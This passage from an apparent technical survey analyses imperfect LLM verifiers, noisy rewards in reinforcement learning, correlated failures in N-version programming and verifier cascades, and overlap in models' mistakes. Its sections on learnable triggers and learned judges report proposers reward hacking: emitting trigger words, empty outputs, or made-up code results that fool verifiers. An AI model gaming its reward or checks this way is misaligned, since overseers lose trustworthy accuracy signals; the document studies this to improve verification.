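Later results show the same gap between generating a correct answer and selecting it. Iyengar finds that up to 10,000 samples per problem from Llama-3-8B include at least one correct answer for 98% of a set of MATH problems, but choosing the most common answer gets only about 43% right. LLM judges may not help much. On another model's answers to MATH500, a judge picked at random from a pool of eight accepted 93% of the correct ones and 51% of the wrong ones, so acceptance multiplied the odds of being correct by only 1.8.

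If the verifier gives a score, a developer can raise the threshold as the budget grows. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, work out how far this can go. They use the ROC curve, which plots the true-accept rate against the false-accept rate as the threshold moves. As the threshold becomes very strict, the odds of a correct answer approach the starting odds multiplied by the slope of the curve at its strict end, where both rates are near zero. With 10% of samples correct, a slope of 10 gives a final accuracy of 0.53, and a slope of 100 gives 0.92. Choosing the highest-scoring of *N* samples leads to the same limit. (A verifier that still accepts some correct outputs at a false-accept rate of exactly zero can reach 100%.)

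With a small sampling budget, accuracy depends on the other end of the curve, where the verifier accepts almost everything. Two verifiers can therefore do equally well with a few samples and very differently with hundreds. Without assumptions about the curve's shape, results up to a given budget are consistent with any eventual accuracy from zero to 100%. Measuring the strict end directly requires many labelled wrong traces.

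Resampling also affects training data when developers train the next model on the accepted traces. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) points out that a larger sampling budget adds more hard problems to the data, and the accepted traces for these problems are mostly wrong. With the verifier above and a problem on which 1% of samples are correct, a single sample has a 5% chance of adding a wrong trace, and 64 samples have a 96% chance of adding at least one.

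### Harder problems and stronger proposers

So far we have treated the verifier's two error rates as fixed, but Zhou and colleagues measured how they vary. They used 15 models, GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and had each model judge solutions from all 15. They took the problems from 12 benchmarks, with 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 testing knowledge and 901 testing reasoning in ordinary language. The verifiers saw no reference answer and wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The researchers rated a problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it.

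Problem difficulty mainly affected the true-accept rate. Gupta and Joshi report that verifiers rejected 49.0% of correct solutions to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. One reason is that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In one case, GPT-4o calculated a probability as 1/5 and rejected a solution that correctly gave 1/3. The false-accept rate had no consistent relationship with difficulty, except that two Qwen3 verifiers using extended reasoning caught more errors on easier problems.

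The proposer's strength had more effect on the false-accept rate. When Qwen2.5-72B judged mathematics solutions, its false-accept rate was 0.32 for wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and 0.83 for wrong solutions by Qwen3-32B. Gupta and Joshi cite this increase as a fall in the true-reject rate from 0.68 to 0.17. Acceptance can multiply the odds that a solution is correct by at most 1/*f*, where *f* is the false-accept rate. This limit falls from 3.1 to 1.2 here, so the verifier barely improves precision with the stronger proposer.

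These figures compare two different proposers, not one proposer before and after training. Only the stronger one comes from the verifier's own family, so the figures alone can't separate the effect of strength from that of family. But Zhou and colleagues found that false accepts increased with proposer strength for nearly all 15 verifiers and in all three subjects, so family can't be the whole explanation. They compared proposers on problems that every proposer got wrong at least once, so different problems can't explain the increase either.

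The proposed explanation is that weak models make visible mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, while strong models, when they go wrong, make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. A separate judge's finding of fewer surface-level errors in stronger models' solutions supports this.

A stronger verifier helped only on some problems. On problems that the models solved 40% to 50% of the time, a verifier's balanced accuracy rose steadily with its own problem-solving ability. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 0.65. When the proposer was strong, GPT-4o added little more as a verifier than Qwen2.5-7B, and neither added much. All of these models are old, and a current verifier would catch more of their errors, but current proposers are stronger too.

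Fixed tests show a similar pattern. Iyengar reports that HumanEval's original tests accept 1.5% of wrong programs by Vicuna-7B and 31% of those by GPT-4o. This is compatible with the finding by Stroebl and colleagues that weaker models have more false positives, because they measure the share of *accepted* programs that are wrong. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time, the strong one is right 90% of the time, and the tests accept every correct program. At Iyengar's acceptance rates, 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's, even though the tests are about twenty times as likely to accept the strong model's mistakes.

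For verifiers that output a score, part of the change in error rates may be a calibration problem. Iyengar applied 19 reward models to answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted more of the larger model's wrong answers. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each proposer so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still accepted more of the larger model's wrong answers. This suggests that the larger model's answers, right and wrong, got higher scores. A new threshold can correct for that, but setting it requires labelled answers from the new proposer.

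### Training with random errors

In reinforcement learning, the verifier's verdict becomes a reward of 1 or 0. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several outputs for each problem, then makes those with rewards above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

Suppose the verifier's errors are random, meaning that they depend only on whether an output is correct. With a share *p* of outputs correct, the expected rewards are:

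- group average: *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*
- correct output, relative to the average: *t* − [*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*] = (1 − *p*)(*t* − *f*)
- wrong output, relative to the average: *f* − [*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*] = −*p*(*t* − *f*)

With a perfect verifier, the last two would be 1 − *p* and −*p*. Random errors therefore multiply the learning signal by

*J* = *t* − *f* = 1 − false-accept rate − false-reject rate

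In the example from the first section, *t* is 0.9, *f* is 0.2 and *J* is 0.7. A correct output gets +0.28 instead of +0.40, and a wrong one gets −0.42 instead of −0.60. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the speed of learning but not its direction.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (*Rate or Fate?*, 2026) use *J* to predict how training will go. In their idealized model, accuracy rises towards 100% for any positive *J*, and errors only slow the rise. At *J* = 0 the reward carries no information, and when *J* is negative, accuracy falls towards zero. They tested this by adding random errors to the reward while training a small Qwen model to write Python, and the direction of learning reversed around *J* = 0, as predicted.

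Real training runs end before the slower ones reach the same accuracy. Gupta and Joshi report that the model in this experiment reached 20.8% accuracy without verifier errors. At *J* = 0.3, it reached 16.0% when most errors were false rejects and 14.6% when most were false accepts. The survey also cites *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025), in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH500 with the rewards flipped for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with none flipped. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, where *J* is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

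If the error rates are known, a developer can correct for random errors. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive a replacement reward that is right on average. It comes from the same algebra as the accuracy correction described earlier:

corrected reward = (reward − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

In the running example, an accepted output gets a reward of 1.14 and a rejected one gets −0.29, so the average reward is exactly 1 for correct outputs and 0 for wrong ones. A second version needs only the false-reject rate, which Cai and colleagues estimate during training by sending some rejected answers to another verifier. Gupta and Joshi report that, with real verifiers, the gains over an uncorrected rule-based reward were 1.2 to 2.8 points. They also report that the second version failed, even with the true error rates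 supplied, when the answer key contained the model's own typical mistakes, which weren't random.

### Errors that a proposer can learn to trigger

A learned verifier with fixed weights often gives the same output the same verdict every time. If errors were instead random and *f* were 0.05, any particular wrong answer would earn the reward 5% of the time, and training would eventually favour a correct answer that earns it 90% of the time. When verdicts are fixed, 5% of the wrong answers earn the reward every time, and the reward does not favour correct answers over them.

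Dorner and colleagues consider training that maximizes the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original proposer. They prove that as the penalty shrinks to zero, the best possible proposer produces the same outputs as the original one would by resampling until acceptance. On a problem where 10% of the original proposer's samples are correct, with *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.05, the best proposer's accuracy would be 67%, whereas the random-error theory predicts 100%.

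The outcome can be much worse if the wrong outputs that the verifier accepts share a feature that is easy to produce. Suppose a proposer is right 30% of the time, and the verifier accepts every correct output and the 1% of wrong outputs that contain a certain word. *J* is 0.99, and the average reward is about 0.31. After subtracting that average, a wrong output with the word gets about +0.69, the same as a correct one. Training makes the word more common, so the false-accept rate rises towards 1 and *J* falls towards zero.

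Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can check every answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B with a perfect verifier, then repeated the training after adding one kind of error at a time. The accuracies below are those that Gupta and Joshi report:

| Error added to the verifier | Effect on the proposer's true accuracy |
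|---|---|
| None | Reached 85.6% |
| Random false accepts or false rejects | Slower to rise, usually with a similar end point |
| Rejects correct answers with certain formatting | Slower to rise, with a similar end point |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Stalled below the level reached with no errors |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stalled at 64.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Fell to 0.6% |

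The formatting error did little lasting harm because the proposers could stop using that formatting. When near misses earned the reward, the false-accept rate rose to almost 1 within about 50 steps. Nearly every output then received the same reward, so the proposers had nothing to learn from.

A proposer can begin with "Certainly" and then do the arithmetic as usual. When the trigger was "python", however, the proposer wrote code it could not run and made up the result, so training rewarded a way of answering that produced wrong answers.

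The initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. Total collapse could occur even when the false-accept rate started very low. In another comparison, a verifier that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer led only to a plateau, while one that accepted a narrower, lopsided set led to collapse despite making strictly fewer errors. The damage depended on how often the proposer already produced the trigger and how far above average outputs containing it scored. A trigger that earned the reward only half the time didn't become common in the proposer's outputs.

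Some false accepts stay harmless because the proposer never learns to produce the outputs that trigger them. Gupta and Joshi cite *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), in which incomplete unit tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points. False accepts didn't become more common over 800 steps, and accuracy on held-out problems barely changed.

### Collapse with learned judges

This problem appeared before models were trained on verifiers' verdicts. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied reward models trained to predict preferences between responses. As they optimized a model against one of these reward models, the score it gave kept rising, but quality as measured by a separate "gold" reward model rose and then fell, an effect known as overoptimization.

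Gupta and Joshi collect several cases in which a proposer found a learned verifier's weakness without being shown it. When Zhao and colleagues trained a proposer on a judge that accepted stock opening phrases, 94% of its outputs became just "Thought Process:". In *AdvJudge-Zero*, training on mathematics problems collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly because the proposer converged on empty outputs within about 170 steps. In *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026), a small proposer's accuracy on grade-school arithmetic fell from 71% to 31% after it was trained on a process reward model's scores.

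Training reward can start to diverge from true accuracy late in training. With the fine-tuned generative verifier in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, the two diverged only after about 450 steps. Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge showed no such divergence, but the proposer was trained against it for only 100 steps.

There is some direct evidence that error rates change during training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used judges to check medical answers against lists of criteria. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answer didn't meet grew from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong judge. Evidence of this kind still covers a narrow range of models. Of the 46 training studies that Gupta and Joshi surveyed, 44 used a Qwen model, and few of the trained models had more than 32 billion parameters.

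### Recalibrating as the proposer changes

The current proposer may no longer write the kinds of outputs that were labeled for the original one, and a fixed adversarial set can't contain triggers nobody has found yet. A developer therefore needs fresh labels on the current proposer's outputs. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both error rates on the proposer's own outputs at the start and end of training. That is a sensible minimum for a published study, but a developer needs to check more often during training, since a proposer can collapse within 170 steps.

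Most of the labels should go to accepted outputs, because a trigger will show up there. If 5% of accepted outputs rely on the same trigger, a random sample of 100 has a 99% chance of containing at least one of them. The sample also gives a direct estimate of precision. A smaller sample of rejected outputs is still needed to estimate how many correct outputs the verifier rejects.

Comparing the training reward with true accuracy on a random sample of all outputs gives a lower bound on the false-accept rate:

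*f* ≥ (average reward − accuracy) / (1 − accuracy)

If the average reward has risen to 0.90 but accuracy measured against the labels is 0.50, the verifier must be accepting at least 80% of wrong outputs.

The fix depends on the cause. If the scores of all outputs have drifted upwards, a new threshold or Platt correction may be enough. Neither helps when a trigger gives wrong outputs the same scores as correct ones, so the verifier itself has to change. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, fine-tuning the judge on triggers found by a search cut the average number of false accepts during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses, although a new search could still find other triggers.

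Occasional correct verdicts only partly offset a faulty verifier. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. When they did this every 10 steps, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing a collapse required a perfect verdict every other step, and the proposer still kept producing the trigger.

A second verifier kept out of training is cheaper than labels and can run at every step. If the first verifier's acceptance rate rises and the second's doesn't, the proposer may have found a weakness in the first. The second must not influence the reward or the choice of checkpoint, or the proposer will be trained or selected against it too. Even then, agreement between the two is only weak evidence that the proposer isn't exploiting the first. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu and colleagues,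 2026), proposers trained against reasoning judges learned to write outputs that also fooled the separate judge used for evaluation.

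## Why does it matter whether proposer and verifier make the same mistakes?

A verifier's false-accept rate is the fraction of a particular proposer's wrong outputs that it accepts, so the rate depends on which mistakes that proposer makes. This is why people advise taking the verifier from another model family. If related models make similar mistakes, a verifier from the proposer's own family will often be given the errors it is worst at spotting. We can use simple probability to calculate how much this would raise the false-accept rate, whether or not it happens in practice.

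### The mix of errors

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of the wrong answers that misread the question and 10% of all other wrong answers. A developer measures its false-accept rate on outputs from a model that misreads the question in a tenth of its wrong answers:

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

The developer then uses the verifier on a proposer that shares its weakness. Half of this proposer's wrong answers misread the question:

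0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50

With 600 correct outputs, 400 wrong ones and a true-accept rate of 0.9, the difference looks like this:

| Whose errors | Misreadings among 400 wrong outputs | Wrong outputs accepted | Precision | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other model's | 40 | 72 | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| The proposer's | 200 | 200 | 0.73 | 0.13 |

Suppose another verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong answers of every kind. It does worse than the first verifier in the developer's test on the other model's errors, with a false-accept rate of 0.30 against 0.18, so a developer relying on that test would choose the first. But the second verifier is better on this proposer's outputs, with a precision of 0.82 against 0.73.

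A verifier's usefulness depends on its false-accept rate on this proposer's errors, and sharing the proposer's weakness is only one of the things that affect that rate. A stronger verifier might also be worst at misreadings but accept only 40% of them and 4% of other errors, giving it a false-accept rate of 0.22 on this proposer, the lowest of the three. Usefulness also depends on the true-accept rate. If the verifier with the uniform 30% false-accept rate accepted only half of the correct answers, its acceptance would multiply the odds that an answer is correct by 1.7, slightly less than the 1.8 for the verifier that shares the proposer's weakness.

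### Why separately written programs fail together

Software engineers faced the same problem decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write programs to the same specification, and the system runs them all and takes the majority output. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and notes that people are trying it again now that language models have made programs easy to write. The method is appealing because two programs that each fail on one input in 1,000 will both fail on only one input in a million, if their failures are independent.

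Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why this is too optimistic. Imagine all the programs that teams might write for a specification, and let *θ*(*x*) be the share of them that fail on input *x*. Choose two of these programs at random. On a given input, they both fail with probability *θ*(*x*)². Averaging over inputs gives

chance that both fail = (average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

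If the programs failed independently, only the first term would remain. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is very unlikely. The programs therefore fail together more often than independent programs would, even if the teams never communicate. When one program fails, the input is probably hard, so the other is more likely to fail too.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended this to teams that use different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, *θ*ᴀ or *θ*ʙ, and the variance becomes a covariance:

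chance that both fail = (average of *θ*ᴀ) × (average of *θ*ʙ) + covariance of *θ*ᴀ and *θ*ʙ

If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose half the inputs involve algebra and half geometry, and the first team's method produces programs that fail on 10% of the algebra and 50% of the geometry. The second team has four methods to choose from:

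| Second team's method | Fails on algebra | Fails on geometry | Fails overall | Both programs fail | Second fails when first has failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the first team's | 10% | 50% | 30% | 13% | 43% |
| Equally good at both | 30% | 30% | 30% | 9% | 30% |
| Opposite strengths | 50% | 10% | 30% | 5% | 17% |
| Opposite strengths, but weaker | 90% | 40% | 65% | 14.5% | 48% |

The last column gives the chance that the check fails when the thing it checks has already failed, which corresponds to a false-accept rate. With the weaker method, the pair does worse than two programs written by the same method, even though the covariance is negative. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, warn that a very different method can be a bad choice, as it is here, if its programs are much less reliable. They also doubt that anyone could justify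 assuming a negative covariance in a real system.

Even small differences in difficulty between inputs can make programs fail together much more often than they would if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee considered a population of programs in which 99% of inputs cause no failures, and the hardest inputs cause only a tenth of the programs to fail. An average program fails on 0.02% of inputs. But on inputs where one program has failed, another fails about 3% of the time, nearly 150 times as often. A majority vote among five programs lowers the failure rate by a factor of about 100. If failures were independent, it would lower the rate by a factor of more than 100,000. They chose these figures for illustration because nobody had measured real ones.

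For verifiers, *θ* is better read as the chance of missing the error in a particular answer than as the difficulty of the problem. Two programs can fail on the same input but give different outputs, and comparing the outputs then reveals that something is wrong. Similarly, a verifier that solves the problem itself and gets a different wrong answer will probably reject the proposer's answer. To falsely accept an answer, the verifier must make the same mistake as the proposer or overlook it, so finding the same problem hard isn't enough. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that harder problems had no consistent effect on the false-accept rate.

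### The Knight and Leveson experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested independence directly. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out shared faults. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

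Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126. The difference is about 100 standard deviations. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The figures for single pairs of programs are more striking. One Virginia program failed on 2,297 inputs and one Irvine program on 936. If they had failed independently, both would have failed on about two of the same inputs, but they both failed on 325. The Irvine program failed on 0.09% of all inputs and on 14% of those where the Virginia program failed.

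Some of the shared failures came from programmers having the same misconceptions. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results at limited precision. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. In other cases the faults seemed unrelated and were sometimes in different parts of the programs, but the same inputs triggered them.

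The result started a long argument. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, describes it in *Software Fault Tolerance* (Avizienis, 1990) as a development process with rules for isolating the teams and explicit requirements for diversity. He and some of his former students said that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom process, and that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. They cited their own experiment with six programming languages, in which they found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 they removed before accepting the programs.

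In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults doesn't measure how often programs fail together, and that their critics had published no test of independence. They added that the critics' 64-page specification prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left the programmers little room to differ. Their best evidence was a later NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities. It also rejected independence, using a method closely related to the critics' own and with one of the critics taking part.

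Knight and Leveson make the stronger case on independence, although both sides relied on students writing small programs. But their experiment shows that diversity can still help, and they never claimed otherwise. The average program failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000, while a majority vote among three failed on about 4 in 100,000, or roughly 17 times less often. If failures were independent, the vote would have failed on only about 1 in a million. The benefit varied, and Littlewood and colleagues point out that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

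The argument continued partly because the failures of interest in aviation are extremely rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability such systems need. Language models fail far more often, so a developer can use a few hundred labelled wrong answers to measure how often a verifier misses a proposer's mistakes, and has little reason to assume independence.

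### Checking the same answer several times

If one check misses too many errors, a system can run several and return an answer only if all of them accept it. *Odds Law* assumes that the checks err independently, in which case each one multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. Han (2026) analyzes the case where their errors are correlated in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*.

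Return to the proposer whose wrong answers are half misreadings. Suppose the verifier's verdicts vary from one run to the next, so that it accepts any given misreading with probability 0.9 and any other wrong answer with probability 0.1. Its false-accept rate on a single check is 0.50. The expected numbers of wrong answers that survive repeated checks are:

| Checks | Misreadings left | Other errors left | All wrong answers left | Prediction from independence |
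|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| 1 | 180 | 20 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 162 | 2 | 164 | 100 |
| 3 | 146 | 0.2 | 146 | 50 |
| 5 | 118 | 0 | 118 | 12.5 |

The first check removes most errors other than misreadings, so misreadings make up 90% of the wrong answers that reach the second check. The verifier then accepts 82% of all the wrong answers in that check. Each check leaves the errors that the verifier is most likely to accept again.

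Han's general version gives every wrong answer its own acceptance probability, *α*. If the verdicts on a given answer are independent once *α* is fixed, that answer passes *k* checks with probability *α*ᵏ. The chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer passes all of them is the average of *α*ᵏ, which is the *k*-th moment of the distribution of *α*:

*m*ₖ = E[*α*ᵏ]

If the verifier accepts every correct answer and a share *p* of the answers are correct, the reliability of what gets through is

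*r*ₖ = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*m*ₖ)

Assuming independence means replacing *m*ₖ with the *k*th power of the average *α*. Whenever *α* varies, this underestimates *m*ₖ for two or more checks, so the predicted reliability is too high.

The correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer measures how much *α* varies. If *ā* is the average of *α*,

*ρ* = variance of *α* / (*ā*(1 − *ā*))

At *ρ* = 0, all wrong answers are equally likely to pass. At *ρ* = 1, the verifier either always accepts a given wrong answer or always rejects it, so repeating the check doesn't help. In the example with misreadings, *ρ* is 0.64.

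For a numerical case, Han takes *ā* = 0.3, *ρ* = 0.3 and *p* = 0.5, and assumes that *α* follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Its two parameters are *a* and *b*, where *a* + *b* = 1/*ρ* − 1 and *a*/(*a* + *b*) = *ā*. Here *a* is 0.7 and *b* is about 1.63, and the moments are simple products:

*m*₅ = (0.7/2.33) × (1.7/3.33) × (2.7/4.33) × (3.7/5.33) × (4.7/6.33) = 0.049

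Each fraction is the chance that a wrong answer passes a check after passing all the earlier ones. This chance rises from 30% at the first check to 74% at the fifth.

| Checks | Reliability if independent | Reliability with *ρ* = 0.3 | Wrong answers that pass the last check, of those that reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.769 | 0.769 | 30% |
| 2 | 0.917 | 0.867 | 51% |
| 3 | 0.974 | 0.913 | 62% |
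| 5 | 0.998 | 0.953 | 74% |
| 10 | 0.999994 | 0.982 | 86% |

After five checks, 4.7% of accepted answers are wrong, about 20 times the 0.24% expected if the checks were independent. Each extra independent check would cut the odds of an error by 70%. With correlated checks, the error rate eventually falls in proportion to *k*<sup>−*b*</sup>, where *k* is the number of checks, so doubling the number of checks divides the error rate by only about three.

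### Blind spots, and checks that do harm

A beta distribution like this one has no wrong answers that pass with certainty. If the verifier has a true blind spot, meaning that a share *B* of the wrong answers passes every time, *m*ₖ can never fall below *B*. However many checks the system runs, reliability can't exceed

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*B*)

With *p* = 0.5 and *B* = 0.1, the limit is 0.91. The series of checks can multiply the odds of a correct answer by at most 1/*B*, which is 10 here. Only a check without the same blind spot can raise the odds further.

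These calculations assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer. Real verifiers reject some, and Han shows that extra checks can then lower reliability. Let each correct answer have its own acceptance probability, *β*, which averages 0.67, and leave the wrong answers as before. A single check is clearly useful, since it accepts correct answers more than twice as often as wrong ones. The reliability of the accepted answers then changes as follows:

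| Checks | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.690 | 0.751 | 0.776 | 0.787 | 0.751 | 0.623 |

If the checks erred independently, an answer that passed all twenty would almost certainly be correct. In this example, reliability falls instead, because some wrong answers pass nearly every time and few correct ones do. A correct answer that passes each check 80% of the time has about a 1% chance of passing twenty in a row, while a wrong answer that passes 95% of the time has a 36% chance. With enough checks, almost all the answers that pass every check are wrong.

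Suppose a system generates answers until one passes its checks. If those checks reject correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones, a larger share of the accepted answers will be wrong than of the answers generated. False rejections can therefore make the returned answer more likely to be wrong, so Han seems mistaken in suggesting that they only take extra time.

### Estimating the correlation

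A developer can estimate *ρ* by running the verifier twice on each of the proposer's own wrong answers. Let *m*₁ be the share of verdicts that accept and *m*₂ the share of answers accepted both times. Then

*ρ* = (*m*₂ − *m*₁²) / (*m*₁(1 − *m*₁))

Suppose the verifier accepts 30% of 1,000 wrong answers on each of two runs, and 153 answers pass both times. If the two runs were independent, we would expect 90 to pass both. The estimated correlation between the runs is therefore (0.153 − 0.09)/0.21, or 0.30. The wrong answers must come from the proposer in question, because another model's errors may have a different distribution of *α*.

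Blind spots are much harder to detect. Han compares a verifier that always accepts a tenth of the wrong answers with one that accepts those same answers 97% of the time. Reliability can never exceed 0.91 with the first verifier but can approach 1 with the second. An answer accepted 97% of the time passes five checks in a row 86% of the time, so five verdicts per answer barely distinguish the two verifiers. It passes 50 in a row only 22% of the time, and Han could tell the verifiers apart with 50 verdicts per answer.

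All of Han's tests use synthetic data. In a simulation of 4,000 wrong answers with a true correlation of 0.30, Han estimated the correlation as 0.274 from two verdicts per answer. A beta distribution fitted to eight verdicts per answer predicted a reliability of 0.954 after five checks, and the true value was 0.953. These results show that the estimates work if the model is right, but the simulated *α* values in the second test were beta-distributed, and a real verifier's may not be.

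Han also assumes that the checks are exchangeable, so that a wrong answer has the same chance of passing each one. Repeated samples from one verifier satisfy this assumption, but verifiers from different families generally don't, so the theory describes the problem more exactly than it describes Han's recommended remedy of changing the model family, the modality or the source of evidence. For two different verifiers, the Littlewood and Miller formula applies instead, with each verifier's probability of accepting a given wrong answer replacing each method's failure rate.

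In the example with misreadings, two checks by the same verifier accept 164 of the 400 wrong answers. Suppose the second check instead comes from a verifier with the opposite weakness, which accepts 10% of misreadings and 90% of other errors. Each verifier alone accepts 200 wrong answers, but only 36 pass both checks, fewer than the 100 expected if the verifiers' mistakes were independent.

### Is family the right guide to shared mistakes?

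This mathematics shows that a verifier is less useful if it tends to accept the errors that the proposer tends to make. It does not show whether a verifier from another family accepts fewer of those errors, which has to be tested. Han assumes that models in the same family share blind spots, but does not test this.

The Knight and Leveson experiment is a reason for caution about assuming that separately written programs will fail on different inputs. The programs came from two universities 3,000 miles apart, yet in Knight and Leveson's first analysis of the faults, every shared fault they found involved programs from both. The programmers had different teachers and used different compilers and computers, but they were solving the same problem, and parts of it were easy to get wrong in the same way.

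Models from different developers could also make the same mistakes, because they may have learned from much of the same text and some errors may be hard for any language model to notice. A verifier from another family would then miss the same errors as the proposer, and a unit test or a calculator would help more. Models from the same family can also differ, for example if the developer has trained one of them specifically to find faults. The next section covers measurements of how much the mistakes of real models overlap.

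A developer choosing between two verifiers can test both on the proposer's own outputs without considering which model family each comes from. With 200 wrong outputs, false-accept rates of 0.50 and 0.30 differ by about four standard errors, which is enough to tell the verifiers apart. The developer also needs a sample of correct outputs to compare the true-accept rates.

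## How similar are the mistakes of different models?

Benchmarks with answer keys provide easily obtained evidence of how similar models' mistakes are. Hundreds of models have answered the same multiple-choice questions, so researchers can count how often two of them get the same question wrong. These counts don't measure false-accept rates, because no model in these tests checks another's work, but a verifier that would have given the same wrong answer as the proposer is probably more likely to accept it.

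### Why agreement needs a baseline

Two accurate models agree most of the time even if their mistakes have nothing in common. If each is right on 95% of four-option questions and they err independently, they give the same answer about 90% of the time. If each is right on only half the questions, they agree on a third of them.

Suppose models A and B each answer 80 of 100 such questions correctly:

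| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 70 | 10 |
| A wrong | 10 | 10 |

The two models choose the same wrong option on six of the ten questions that both get wrong. This rate of agreement when both are wrong, here 0.60, is the simplest measure of shared mistakes. It would be 0.33 if the models picked among the three wrong options at random. The rate doesn't depend on how often both models are wrong, so it would still be 0.60 if they were both wrong on only five questions and agreed on three.

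Error consistency, which comes from research comparing image classifiers with people, measures how often they are wrong together:

error consistency = (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

Here *o* is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, and *e* is the share expected from independent models with the same accuracies. In the example, *o* is 0.80 and *e* is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so error consistency is 0.12/0.32, or 0.375. A value of zero means the two models agree as often as independent models would. This measure has the weakness of counting two different wrong answers as agreement.

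Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combine the two ideas in a measure called CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement. It has the same form as error consistency, but *o* is now the probability that the models choose the same option, if each picks according to the probabilities it assigns:

*o* = average over questions of Σ *p*₁(option) × *p*₂(option)

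*e* = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) × average of 1/(number of options − 1)

Here *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. If A and B always put all their probability on one option, *o* is 0.76, made up of 70 shared right answers and six shared wrong ones. The chance level *e* is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 0.653, and CAPA is 0.107/0.347, or 0.31. CAPA would be 0.42 if A and B had chosen the same wrong option on all ten questions that both got wrong, and 0.13 if they had never chosen the same one. The independent pair with 95% accuracy has a CAPA of zero, although those two models agree on far more questions than A and B.

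These chance levels assume that models are equally likely to choose each wrong option. Suppose one wrong option receives 70% of the wrong answers and the other two receive 15% each. Two models that err independently will agree on 54% of the questions that both get wrong, not 33%. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore sets a separate baseline for each question, based on how often other models choose the same wrong answer to it.

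### The same wrong answers on two leaderboards

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison of models' mistakes, covering more than 350 models from two public leaderboards. On Stanford's HELM, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. On a leaderboard hosted by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options.

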